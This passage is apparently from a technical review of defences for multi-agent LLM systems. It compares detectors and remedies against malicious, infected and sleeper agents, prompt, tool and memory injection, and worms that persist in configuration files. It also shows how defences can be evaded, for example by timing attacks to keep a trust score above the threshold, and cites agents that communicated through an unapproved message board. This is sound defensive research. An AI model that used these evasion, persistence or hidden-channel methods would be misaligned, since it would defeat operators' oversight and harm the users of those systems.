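Here u is a random direction of length 1, ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the original vector, and α is 0.8. The artificial outlier therefore lies at a distance of 80% of the original vector's length. For each agent, a small neural network combines the agent's own text vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average over the whole network. Training makes the resulting vectors zᵢ of honest agents similar to one another and pushes the corrupted ones away from them. In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all agents:

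s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ).

BlindGuard gives an agent a high suspicion score if it resembles few others, which identifies attackers only while honest agents are in the majority. Suppose A5 and A6 are malicious in the complete graph, and similarity is 1 between agents on the same side and 0 between agents on opposite sides. Honest agents then score −4/6 and malicious ones −2/6, so BlindGuard correctly ranks A5 and A6 as most suspicious. If A5 and A6 persuade A3 and A4, those four agents score −4/6, while A1 and A2 score −2/6. BlindGuard then cuts off A1 and A2, the last honest agents with the right answer. A detector of this type can therefore do worse than no detector if it acts after the attack has spread to most agents.

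In Miao and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard detected attacks better than BlindGuard when it had been trained on labelled examples of them. On CSQA, with the agents connected in a chain, G-Safeguard had an AUC of 100% and cut the third-round ASR from 42.3% to 19.3%, while BlindGuard had an AUC of 80% and cut the ASR to 23.7%. BlindGuard did better on memory attacks that G-Safeguard's training had not covered, with an AUC of 73% to 79%. BlindGuard also added little delay, with three rounds taking 0.56 minutes on average, compared with 0.53 without it.

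Two features of the tests favoured BlindGuard. First, it always flagged three agents, which was the number of malicious ones, but a real defender doesn't know that number. With a score threshold instead, the ASR under memory attacks rose from 9.3% to 15.7% in the star and from 8.7% to 15.0% in the random graph, although it changed little in the chain and the tree. Second, every agent could answer the attack-free test questions alone, so isolating some honest agents would have barely affected accuracy. With or without a defence, accuracy on those questions stayed between 88% and 92% in the prompt-attack setting and between 98% and 100% in the memory-attack setting. This result does not carry over to a pipeline, where isolating an honest agent removes work that later agents need.

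The trained network helps less than one would expect from its design, because much of the signal comes from malicious agents writing something different from the rest. When Miao and colleagues applied the similarity score directly to the untrained text vectors, they got an AUC of 72.9% for memory attacks in the chain, against 73.8% for the full method. For prompt attacks, training raised the AUC from 66% to 86% in the star but lowered it slightly in the random graph.

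This also explains the errors that Miao and colleagues describe. On a probability question about whether a pupil will have to hand in his homework, some malicious agents stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. BlindGuard missed them and flagged honest agents that used an unusual format or made an extra assumption. In another case, it flagged the honest hub of a star and missed a malicious leaf. This contained the attack but also stopped the leaves from collaborating.

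A harmful instruction may take up only a few words of a long, ordinary reply, and one vector for the whole reply can dilute it. To catch such cases, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, designed XG-Guard, which embeds each token (a word or part of a word) as well as the whole reply. It averages all agents' vectors into a "theme" for the conversation and scores each agent by its distance from the theme, once for whole replies and once for tokens. It puts the two scores on a common scale and adds them:

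s = s_reply + Cov · s_token.

Cov is the covariance of the two sets of scores, which is positive if they tend to rise together. If they rank agents in opposite orders, Cov is negative and the formula reverses the sign of the token scores. For example, if Cov is −0.5, an agent with a reply score of 2 and a token score of −1.5 gets 2.75. The reversal is meant for conversations in which a few malicious words have shifted the token theme towards the attacker. The token scores also show a human reviewer which words led to the flag, which neither G-Safeguard nor BlindGuard can do.

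Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard needs no labelled attacks. Its positive training examples pair an honest agent with the theme of its own conversation, and its negative examples pair the agent with the theme of a different one. This training is better suited to detecting an agent that suddenly asks for passwords in a discussion of geography than one that argues for a wrong answer to the question under discussion, because the second agent stays on the theme.

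### Working backwards from the final answer

Disagreement is a less useful clue if the attacker imitates the other agents' wording and changes only a few details. *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each agent by its contribution to the group's final answer, regardless of how its messages read.

One detection method first turns the conversation into a signed graph. Each agent has a separate node for every round, and each message is an edge from its sender in one round to its receiver in the next. A language model outside the network compares each message with the receiver's next output and gives the edge a sign gᵢⱼ of +1 if the message supported that output, −1 if the two conflict, and 0 if the message made little difference.

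Scores then pass backwards through it. In the last round, an agent scores +1 if its answer matches the group's final answer and −1 otherwise. An earlier node that wrote to kᵢ others gets

S(i) = (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ S(j).

Wu and colleagues average each agent's scores over all rounds to get its overall score. They flag an agent and remove its messages if its overall score differs from the other agents' by at least 1.5 on average, where the largest possible difference is 2. They argue that this rule should catch both failed and successful attacks, because a malicious agent ends up with a very low overall score if its attack fails and a very high one if it succeeds.

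The six-agent complete graph casts doubt on the second half of that argument. Assume two rounds, a malicious A6 and a judge that always assigns the right sign. If the attack fails, A6 scores −1 in both rounds and every honest agent scores +1, so the difference is 2 and the rule flags A6. If A6 persuades everyone, it scores +1 in both rounds. The honest agents score −1 in the first round, because their correct messages conflict with what everyone later writes, and +1 in the second, because they now agree with the final answer. They average 0, so the difference is 1 and the rule does not flag A6. If A6 persuades three of the five, which is enough to win a majority vote, the difference is 1.4 and the rule still does not flag it.

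Wu and colleagues report that their defence detected 91% to 93% of malicious agents on MMLU questions with GPT-4o, compared with 87% to 89% for G-Safeguard. These rates are compatible with the calculation if most attacks failed, which seems likely because the attack reduced the accuracy of a flat group of five agents only from 89% to 76%. Their defence restored accuracy to 86%, and G-Safeguard restored it to 85%. The test used 100 questions in each of five subjects, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

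The advantage was larger when the attacker imitated other agents by copying their text with small changes of meaning. In the flat group, Wu and colleagues' method detected this attack in 95% of cases and G-Safeguard in 83%. Task accuracy was 90% with Wu and colleagues' method and 81% with G-Safeguard. When the researchers replaced the backward step with picking the agent with the lowest average score, the average detection rate in the flat group over five kinds of attack fell from 92% to 86%.

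Wu and colleagues also claim that G-Safeguard needs retraining for each new graph, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' results on larger networks. Wu and colleagues' own experiment supports a weaker claim. When they kept changing the topology and the attack, G-Safeguard's average detection rate fell by three to five points, while their own method's rate held steady.

Scoring cannot begin until the group has reached its final answer, so the method can repair that answer or protect later tasks, but it cannot stop an agent from deleting a file before then. It also needs one call to the judging model per message, or 30 for each exchange in the complete graph of six agents. The judge reads text that an attacker wrote, so the attacker could target it too.

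### Checking a message before delivery

SAIGuard avoids the round of exposure by examining each message before the recipient reads it. It encodes every agent's role, memory, tools and history as a vector, attaches the new message to the recipient's vector, and runs a graph neural network in which each layer stands for one round of communication. The simulation doesn't use a language model to generate replies, so it predicts changes in the agents' vectors rather than what they would write. The network in *SAIGuard* has two layers, so in the six-agent chain a message to A1 can affect the simulated states of A2 and A3 but not those of A4 to A6.

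To decide whether the predicted effect is abnormal, SAIGuard uses a decoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the simulated states of honest conversations. The decoder should reconstruct unfamiliar states badly. SAIGuard measures the error for each agent and for the network as a whole, and sets each threshold from errors in honest conversations:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an error from the median. If the median error is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19. SAIGuard flags the message if any agent's error or the network's error exceeds its threshold. It then blocks the message if it came from outside, or asks the honest sender to write a new one if someone tampered with it on the way.

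For normally distributed errors, this threshold gives one false alarm in about 740 checks. With six agents, each message needs seven checks, and the complete graph carries 30 messages per round. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round would be about 25%. Each false alarm does little harm, because rewriting a message delays the work but leaves the edge in place.

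The case for simulating the whole network rests partly on a pilot run with six agents. After a tool attack, no agent's state had changed by more than 3%, but the combined state had changed by 52%. This contrast may be due more to the measure than to the attack. If the combined state is a sum or an average, changes this small can produce a 52% change only if the agents' normal states nearly cancel out, which makes the baseline very small. A later test on PoisonRAG also suggests that the simulation's benefit is modest. The full method had an F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, of 98.7%, compared with 96.0% without the simulation.

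### Four detectors in one test

*SAIGuard* compares all these detectors except Wu and colleagues' method. Each network had eight agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini and faced three attack instances. The figures are averages over the four topologies. Accuracy is the share of tasks that at least half of the agents answered correctly. In the hijacking attack, the attacker altered messages between honest agents.

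| Defence | Prompt attack: accuracy / ASR | Tool attack: accuracy / ASR | Memory attack: accuracy / ASR | Hijacked messages: accuracy / ASR | Average: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% / 19.3% | 40.2% / 54.1% | 52.7% / 51.2% | 77.7% / 14.0% | 63.8% / 34.6% |
| BlindGuard | 86.0% / 12.5% | 55.0% / 28.1% | 75.2% / 39.8% | 88.1% / 0.8% | 76.1% / 20.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 87.3% / 9.4% | 66.9% / 18.1% | 77.8% / 39.7% | 86.1% / 2.3% | 79.5% / 17.4% |
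| XG-Guard | 87.0% / 9.1% | 68.2% / 17.5% | 78.4% / 39.0% | 87.0% / 0.5% | 80.1% / 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 88.0% / 8.5% | 88.2% / 9.6% | 94.3% / 3.4% | 89.0% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 5.4% |

All four defences improved both accuracy and ASR for every type of attack. G-Safeguard and XG-Guard performed almost equally well on these attacks, even though XG-Guard doesn't use labelled examples. BlindGuard was weaker, mainly against tool attacks. SAIGuard performed best, almost entirely because of its results on tool and memory attacks.

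SAIGuard's own developers ran the test, and some of them also worked on BlindGuard and XG-Guard. A more serious problem is that the defences responded differently to detection. The three older ones isolated the agents they flagged, whereas SAIGuard replaced each malicious prompt it detected with a benign one, which turned the attacker into another honest agent.

This replacement raises measured accuracy. Suppose that three of the eight agents are malicious, that every detector identifies them perfectly, and that each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. After isolation, the three malicious agents still give wrong answers, so at least four of the five honest agents must be right, which happens 74% of the time. After replacement, all eight agents are honest and any four right answers are enough, which happens 99% of the time, a gain of 25 points with no difference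 in detection.

In the memory-attack column, the three isolating defences similarly have ASRs between 39.0% and 39.8%, close to the 37.5% of agents that are malicious. If the measure includes the malicious agents' own answers, isolation could not have reduced it much further, however good the detector. This would also help explain why results for the same defence differ so much between papers. For G-Safeguard in a GPT-4o-mini chain with PoisonRAG data, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 10%, Miao and colleagues 4%, and *SAIGuard* 35%. To compare the detectors themselves, a study would have to apply the same remedy after each one and report each detector's missed attackers and false isolations separately.

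## Cutting agents off, repairing them and letting them back

Once a detector has flagged an agent, the main options are to prune the agent's outgoing edges, prune all its edges, replace it, clean its memory or quarantine it. A quarantined agent also loses its tools and its access to shared files, and its state stays frozen for inspection.

| Remedy | What can still leak | What work the network loses |
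|---|---|---|
| Prune outgoing edges | Content that others have already read; the agent's vote, final answer and tool actions | The agent's contributions and anything that reaches others only through it |
| Prune all edges | The same, although the agent no longer learns what the others are doing | The same, and the agent can't finish its own part with fresh input |
| Replace the agent | Content that others have already read and may send to the replacement | The old agent's notes and unfinished work |
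| Clean its memory | Whatever the cleaning misses; new infection from neighbours | Honest notes that the cleaning deletes along with the bad ones |
| Quarantine | Content that others have already read or saved | All of the agent's work until someone releases it |

Almost every row includes content that other agents have already read, because these remedies act only on the suspected agent. A milder option is to leave the agent connected but bar it from risky operations, as T-Guard does.

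### A compromised hub

Suppose the five leaves of the six-agent star each read one document, and A1, the hub, combines their findings into a report. A6, one of the leaves, is malicious. In round 1 it sends malicious content to A1, and in round 2 the infected A1 sends that content to all the leaves. The detector then flags A1, which has spread the content more widely than A6.

If the defence prunes A1's five outgoing edges, the leaves receive nothing more from it. But A1 still reads their findings and writes the report, so the user gets the attacker's version. If the defence prunes all ten edges and discards A1's output, no compromised agent can reach another and the attack stops. However, the agents can no longer complete the task. Each leaf has read only one of the five documents and cannot get the rest, so even a vote among the leaves would not produce the report.

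Replacing A1 with a clean agent keeps the edges, but the new hub reads A6's messages in the next round. If they infect it 30% of the time, it has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of staying clean for three rounds, and less if infected leaves repeat the content. The defence therefore has to cut off A6 as well, which loses one document out of five. The leaves must also resend their findings, because the new hub has no notes. Choosing this combination requires identifying A6 as the source and A1 as its victim, which a detector with a single "suspicious" label cannot do.

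### Separating attackers from the agents they infect

In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that distinguishes infected agents from malicious ones. They call an agent infected if the attacker does not control it but its answer changes from right at the start to wrong in a later round. To test whether infected agents matter, they let malicious agents act for one round, then defended either against those agents alone or against the infected ones too. When they defended against the malicious agents alone, the attack success rate in the third round was 30% higher for tool attacks and 11% higher for memory attacks.

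INFA-Guard builds on G-Safeguard's graph neural network. For each agent, the network's input combines the agent's latest message, the change since its previous message and the average of all its messages. The change helps distinguish malicious agents, which argue for the wrong answer from the start, from infected agents, which start with the right answer and then switch to the wrong one. The network estimates the probability that each agent is malicious and the probability that it is infected.

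The topology helps to tell them apart. An infected agent must have picked up the content from an agent whose messages it reads, so at least one of those neighbours should be malicious or infected. During training, INFA-Guard adds a penalty for predictions that break this rule:

penalty = P_inf · (1 − a)² · (1 − b)².

P_inf is the probability that the agent is infected, a is the highest probability of being malicious among its neighbours, and b is the highest probability of being infected among them. If P_inf is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour is instead 90% likely to be malicious, a rises to 0.9 and the penalty falls below 0.01.

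INFA-Guard applies the rule again after classification. If it has labelled an agent infected but none of the agent's neighbours compromised, it clears the agent when the nearest detected attacker is more than two steps away and the agent's infection probability is not clearly rising. Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbour. It also tracks a smoothed infection probability for each agent it has labelled benign, and flags a neighbour if this probability rises by 0.05 or more in a round. Because the smoothing gives a new value a weight of 0.3, a raw probability 17 percentage points above the previous smoothed value is enough.

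This could cause false isolations in a star network. Each leaf reads only the hub, so the hub is blamed whenever a leaf's score jumps. Another weakness is that an agent that abandons a right answer through its own mistake counts as infected under Zhou and colleagues' definition, even though no neighbour misled it. Their proof that every infected agent has a compromised neighbour assumes that this never happens.

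INFA-Guard then replaces each malicious agent with a copy of the agent least likely to be malicious, including its model, role, memory and tools. It leaves infected agents in place and has a separate language model rewrite their replies. It keeps the edges in both cases, and infected agents can recover as they read more honest messages. Copying does little harm in a debate among interchangeable agents, but in the installation example, replacing the planner with a copy of the browsing agent would leave the network without a planner.

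### INFA-Guard against G-Safeguard

Zhou and colleagues compared the two defences on random topologies after three rounds. They used the same five data sets and per-agent ASR as Wang and colleagues did for G-Safeguard. Task success is the share of tasks in which the majority of agents answer correctly or, for tool attacks, resist the attack. Each cell gives G-Safeguard's result first and INFA-Guard's second.

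| Attack | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | Task success, GPT-4o-mini | ASR, Qwen3-235B | Task success, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 31.7% / 23.3% | 68.3% / 76.7% | 26.3% / 13.4% | 78.3% / 86.7% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 17.5% / 15.0% | 81.7% / 85.0% | 22.7% / 20.0% | 78.3% / 81.7% |
| Prompt, GSM8K | 6.7% / 6.7% | 93.3% / 93.3% | 3.3% / 3.3% | 96.7% / 96.7% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | 13.1% / 2.1% | 88.7% / 98.3% | 7.3% / 3.7% | 93.3% / 98.3% |
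| Memory, PoisonRAG | 18.0% / 6.1% | 83.3% / 96.7% | 13.3% / 8.7% | 88.3% / 91.7% |

INFA-Guard was better or equal throughout, with an ASR 5.8 percentage points lower on average. The 33% reduction in the paper's abstract matches a comparison with no defence. Nearly all the task success rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per data set. If so, the gap on CSQA is five tasks and the gap on MMLU is two. Another defence, AgentSafe, which uses tiered access rules, beat INFA-Guard in at least one test, cutting the ASR of tool attacks on Qwen3-235B to 0.3%.

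The round-by-round results give better evidence that treating infected agents helps. Under tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR with G-Safeguard rose from 9.3% in the first round to 13.1% in the third, while with INFA-Guard it fell from 6.2% to 2.1%. This fits the idea that G-Safeguard's pruning left infected agents in the network and INFA-Guard's rewriting cured them. Under memory attacks, 11.2 points of the 11.9-point gap between the two defences were already present after the first round, so INFA-Guard's advantage there seems to come mostly from correcting replies immediately rather than from preventing later spread.

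The rewriting model was told to remove harmful content and give the correct answer, and it ran on GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrected. G-Safeguard had no such help, so this comparison, like SAIGuard's, does not separate the effect of detection from the effect of the remedy. Removing the remedy from INFA-Guard raised the ASR to 12.9% and lowered task success to 86.5%, a larger loss than removing any part of the detector caused.

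The same tests included AgentXposed-Kick, a defence that uses a theory of personality to question agents and expels those it suspects. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 35.7% with this defence and 18.0% with none. A version that questions agents in the same way but steers suspects back to their task had an ASR of 26.7%. The increase therefore seems to come partly from the questioning and partly from the expulsion.

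INFA-Guard transferred to larger networks without retraining. With 50 agents, it kept the attack success rate in the third round at 9.2%, compared with 17.3% without a defence. It used 7% to 9% more tokens than an unprotected network. It must observe one round of messages before it can act, and training it requires labelled examples of both malicious and infected agents.

### Sleeper agents and false isolation

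Some malicious agents do honest work until a particular kind of request triggers them. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls these sleeper agents. One response is to block an agent permanently the first time it does something suspicious, but this also removes honest agents, because language models sometimes make strange mistakes without any attacker. If each honest agent independently caused a false alarm in 5% of tasks, on average about three in five would be blocked after 20 tasks.

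DynaTrust keeps a record instead. An auditing model checks every instruction that one agent sends to another and lets clearly safe ones through. For the rest, DynaTrust selects a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror's vote has a weight equal to its trust score times its stated confidence. The verdict decides whether the instruction goes through, and it also changes the sender's trust score:

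T = α/(α + β).

A safe instruction adds w to α, and an unsafe one adds wΨ to β. The factor w is larger for sensitive tasks, and Ψ is a penalty much greater than 1, so an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. DynaTrust isolates an agent when its trust T falls below 0.3.

For example, suppose w is 1, Ψ is 10, and an agent starts with α = 1 and β = 0. After 20 safe instructions, its score is still 1. One unsafe instruction then lowers it to 21/31, or 0.68, and the agent needs 19 more safe ones to reach 0.8. Five unsafe instructions in a row after the first 20 safe ones would push the score below 0.3. A new agent's score would fall to 0.09 after its first unsafe instruction.

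A long good record therefore protects an honest agent from isolation after one mistake, but it also protects a patient attacker. With these values, an agent that sends five safe instructions before each unsafe one never scores below 0.3. DynaTrust can still block individual unsafe instructions, but any that the auditors miss count as safe and raise the attacker's score.

In a case study by Li and colleagues, a system containing a sleeper agent ran for 100 turns, 20 of which were attacks. The sleeper's trust score dropped at attacks such as those on turns 7 and 34, then partly recovered. It didn't fall below the threshold until turn 69, when it reached 0.226. This is slow, given the paper's claim that the method makes trust collapse rapidly after a single confident detection.

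### Who comes back

DynaTrust isolates an agent by removing all its edges, in both directions. A replica then takes over the agent's role and neighbours but starts with an empty memory. The original agent can regain trust only before it is isolated, because it needs edges to earn trust. In the case study, the replica reached a score of about 0.95 within three turns.

A replica helps if the trigger was in the old agent's memory. If the trigger is in the model's weights, a replica running on the same model inherits it and soon has almost full trust. Li and colleagues probably did not test this case, because they assigned some coding agents to be sleepers and used a separate language model to write the sleepers' attacks. A replica without that assignment would have been clean.

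The tests of DynaTrust covered four multi-agent frameworks with five models each. Programming tasks outnumbered attacks five to one. The share of attacks stopped excludes those that the agents' own model refused.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Programming tasks completed | Benign tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
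| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Immediate isolation stopped slightly more attacks than DynaTrust but reduced task completion by 19 percentage points, compared with half a point for DynaTrust. Much of DynaTrust's benefit came from keeping a history. Without it, the same auditor and jury stopped about 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.6% of benign tasks, averaged over the twenty combinations of framework and model. The paper reports a success rate above 86% for DynaTrust in every combination, but its figure for AutoGen with DeepSeek-V3 is 85.4%.

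The false positive rate counts tasks, so it does not show how many honest agents DynaTrust cut off. Li and colleagues acknowledge that malicious agents who dominate one speciality could clear each other as jurors, and attackers may also try to get honest agents isolated.

### Infections that survive in files

Cutting edges and replacing agents does little if the agents reload a file that contains the attack. In the AgentWorm tests on OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials. The attacker's content was still in the configuration file after every restart, so restarting an agent does not clean it.

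They also tested two controls that come with OpenClaw. One limits the agent to a few read-only commands or blocks all commands. The other runs the agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that discards all file changes when the session ends. The rates below cover four models.

| Stage of the attack | No control | Command limits | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content lodges in the configuration | 79% | 75% | 0% |
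| Harmful command runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the content on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

The command limits stopped the payload but hardly affected the copying, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate function that the limits do not cover. The overall attack success rate does not reflect this because it counts only trials in which all three stages succeed. It was 0% under both controls, even though most agents under command limits still infected others.

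The sandbox broke the cycle because the content never reached the real configuration file. It would not stop an attack that spreads by message within a single session, and it discards legitimate changes that the agent needs to keep. Few people seem to use the sandbox or the command limits. Zhang and colleagues found configuration files on GitHub for 14 active deployments and 36 backups, and none had either control switched on.

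Cleaned agents can also catch the infection again. The same researchers projected an outbreak with a version of the SIS model in which each agent has five contacts per cycle. Even when the defender cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, the infection settled at 37% to 58% of all agents, depending on the model. According to their equations, it dies out only if the share cleaned per cycle exceeds

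kp/(1 + kp),

where k is the number of contacts and p the attack's success rate. With five contacts, the defender would have to clean 67% of infected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model tested, and 81% for Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant. These are projections from laboratory success rates, but they suggest that a defender should close the route of infection before cleaning.

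A thorough clean also has to cover more than one file. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the old agent's memory, start-up configuration, add-on skills or synchronised profile can infect a new model. Restoring backups may also bring the infection back if the attacker has reached them. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding all of this stored state, revoking the agent's credentials and switching off synchronisation and automatic forwarding.

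Matsuoka also calculates an example with two classes of agent. The infection would die out within either class alone, but feedback between them raises its growth factor to 1.092 per generation, so it spreads. Controls on isolation and persistence reduce the factor to 0.381. Cutting only the links between the two classes would also bring it below 1, and would be less disruptive than isolating every agent if the classes can work separately.

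### Blocking the return of tainted content

Zha and Wang tried removing permissions in one agent framework. Switching off messaging stopped the attack from spreading, but it still persisted in the agent's files. When they switched off file writing instead, the attack did not persist but still spread by message. Removing both permissions prevented both spread and persistence, but the agent could no longer do its ordinary work.

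Their own defence, RTW-A, leaves most permissions in place and blocks the sequence of events that a persistent worm needs. It labels a file as tainted if its content came from outside or from an agent that had read untrusted text. An agent with high-risk powers cannot load a tainted file into its context, but a local tool can still check or compile the file and return a limited result, such as an error code.

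RTW-A also prevents agents from changing the files that define their identity and policies while they are running. New notes for long-term memory go into a holding area, and the system promotes only structured entries of approved types. Agents often have to read web pages and incoming messages, which no earlier write has marked as tainted. RTW-A therefore lets an agent read such text, but the agent then needs approval for high-risk actions until someone resets its context or an outside check clears it.

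Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no worm can write itself to a file, re-enter an agent's context and trigger a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the system intercepts every relevant read and action, that labels survive between sessions, that the starting files are clean and that the language model can't remove its own labels. An agent with unmonitored access to the file system would break the first assumption.

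The rules can also add a lot of work, because sending a message to another agent counts as a high-risk action. In the installation example, the browsing agent would need approval to send the planner its summary of the web page. If a person approves every summary, the agents save people much less work. If a program approves them, it has to recognise harmful summaries, which is already difficult for content filters. In the researchers' tests on one framework, RTW-A blocked all their attacks without disrupting ordinary work, but they published no figures for wrongly blocked actions or added delay.

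### Channels missing from the graph

A shared file adds edges to the graph, just as a shared message history does. Suppose the six agents in the one-way chain can all read and write the same notes file. If the defence prunes A3's only outgoing edge, A3 can still reach the other five through the file. A graph defence therefore has to treat shared files, memory and tool outputs as edges, and remove an agent's access to them when it isolates that agent.

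A defender can list only the channels it knows about. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI agents communicated through a message board that nobody had approved during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt, 2026), so they would have had no edges between them on a graph of the intended channels. Before relying on isolation, a defender therefore needs to monitor actual network traffic and file access for routes missing from the graph.

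## Trust weights on links

Lowering the trust weight on an edge, instead of pruning the edge, keeps a suspected agent's work available and reduces the harm from a false alarm. To judge how far to lower a weight, a defender needs a model of how agents respond to each other's messages. Abedini and colleagues, who study stubborn attackers, use a model from sociology that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed to describe how people revise their opinions in a discussion.

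### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Each agent i has a belief bᵢ(t) in round t, which gives a probability to every possible answer. It also has a prior belief sᵢ, the view it formed before reading any messages. In each round, the agent mixes its prior, its current belief and its peers' beliefs:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

Here γᵢ is agent i's stubbornness, its attachment to its prior (in the epidemic model, γ was the recovery rate). Its resistance to peers, αᵢ, determines how much of the remaining weight stays on its current belief. Agent i gives agent j the trust weight wᵢⱼ, and the trust weights each agent gives add up to 1.

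If γ is 1/3 and α is 1/2, the three terms count equally. Suppose such an agent starts by giving the attacker's answer a probability of 0, and its only peer is the attacker, who is certain of it. The agent's probability rises to 1/3 in the first round and 4/9 in the second, and approaches 1/2. The end point depends on a single number, the peer pull:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

In the long run, an agent's belief combines its peers' beliefs, with weight ψ, and its own prior, with weight 1 − ψ. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), beliefs in the standard form of the model settle if every agent can reach every other along the edges and at least some agents are stubborn. Each final belief is then a fixed weighted average of the priors.

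### One agent that never moves

An attacker that never changes its belief captures the whole group if no honest agent has any attachment to its prior (γ = 0) and every honest agent reads the attacker, either directly or through others. Beliefs stop changing only when each honest agent's belief equals the weighted average of its senders' beliefs. At that point, the honest agent with the lowest belief in the attacker's answer can match its senders' average only if every sender with positive weight has that same belief. The same is true of those senders' own senders, and so on back to the attacker, who is certain. The lowest belief therefore equals the attacker's, so every honest agent is certain of the attacker's answer.

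The attacker needs neither a good reputation nor better reasoning for this, and lowering its trust weight only delays the result. Suppose that α is 1/2 in the complete graph of six agents, and that the five honest agents start with a belief of 0 in the attacker's answer. Their belief passes 50% after seven rounds if the attacker's weight is 0.2, and after 28 rounds if it is 0.05. The delay can still be useful when a task ends early. After three rounds, their belief is 27% with a weight of 0.2 and 7% with a weight of 0.05.

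Resistance to peers also only slows an agent's movement toward its end point, which only attachment to the prior can change. When γ is 0, the peer pull is 1 for any α below 1, so an agent that yields slowly reaches the same end point as one that yields quickly.

### The attacker's share of the final opinion

When honest agents are partly stubborn, the group's average final opinion is a weighted average of all the priors. Abedini and colleagues calculate the weight on the attacker's prior, which is the attacker's share. For N agents, where honest agents have peer pull ψ and give the attacker trust weight w, the share is:

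- at the hub of a star: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N
- in a complete graph: 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))]
- at a leaf of a star: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))]

The term 1/N is the attacker's own opinion, which counts towards the group's average. Leaving it out gives the attacker's share of the honest agents' opinion, a better guide to the harm done. For six agents and a peer pull of 0.5, the results are:

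| Attacker's position | Share of group opinion, w = 0.2 | Share of group opinion, w = 0.05 | Share of honest agents' opinion, w = 0.2 | Share of honest agents' opinion, w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Complete graph | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Leaf | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

An agent that trusts five senders equally gives each a weight of 0.2. Lowering the attacker's weight to 0.05 removes more than two thirds of its influence on honest agents when the attacker is in the complete graph or at a leaf of the star. An attacker at the hub keeps all its influence, because trust weights are relative. Each leaf reads only the hub, so it gives the hub all its trust, however little the defender trusts the hub. In this model, a defender can reduce a malicious hub's influence only by making the leaves more stubborn or giving them another source.

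The formulas also give the peer pull above which the attacker's prior outweighs all the others together. With six agents, this threshold is 0.4 for an attacker at the hub. In the complete graph, it is 0.77 if the attacker's weight is 0.2, and 0.93 if the weight is 0.05. Adding honest agents helps in the complete graph and against a malicious leaf, if the attacker's weight shrinks as the network grows. It hardly helps against a malicious hub, because each new leaf is as exposed as the old ones.

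### How well the model fits language models

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues gave groups of agents 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, each with five possible answers. The agents gave a probability for each answer in every round, and the researchers later fitted the model's parameters to these probabilities. Over ten rounds, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, ranged from 0.85 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.5 in between. When the researchers fitted the model only to rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97.

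These figures are less impressive than they look. Beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might have done nearly as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The prompts also favoured the model. They instructed highly agreeable agents to shift their beliefs by 70% to 80% when a peer gave reasons, and moderately agreeable ones to shift by 30% to 40% when a peer exposed a real flaw. The model assumes that agents move part of the way towards their peers, so it should fit agents instructed to do that and may fit other agents less well.

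One of the paper's examples also shows that the attacker can influence its own trust weight. Six agents in a star network had to choose a tool for a user who wanted to send a text message and check an account balance. The right tool was SMS_v2, but the malicious leaf argued that this obvious name was a decoy and that the real tool was petFood. All five honest agents started with the right answer. One round later, the hub's probability for petFood had risen from about 10% to 80%, although the four honest leaves all favoured SMS_v2. The other leaves followed in the next round, and the group never recovered. The model can reproduce the hub's jump only if the malicious leaf had almost 80% of the weight in the hub's update. A trust defence therefore has to counteract the persuasiveness of the message.

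### Share and attack success

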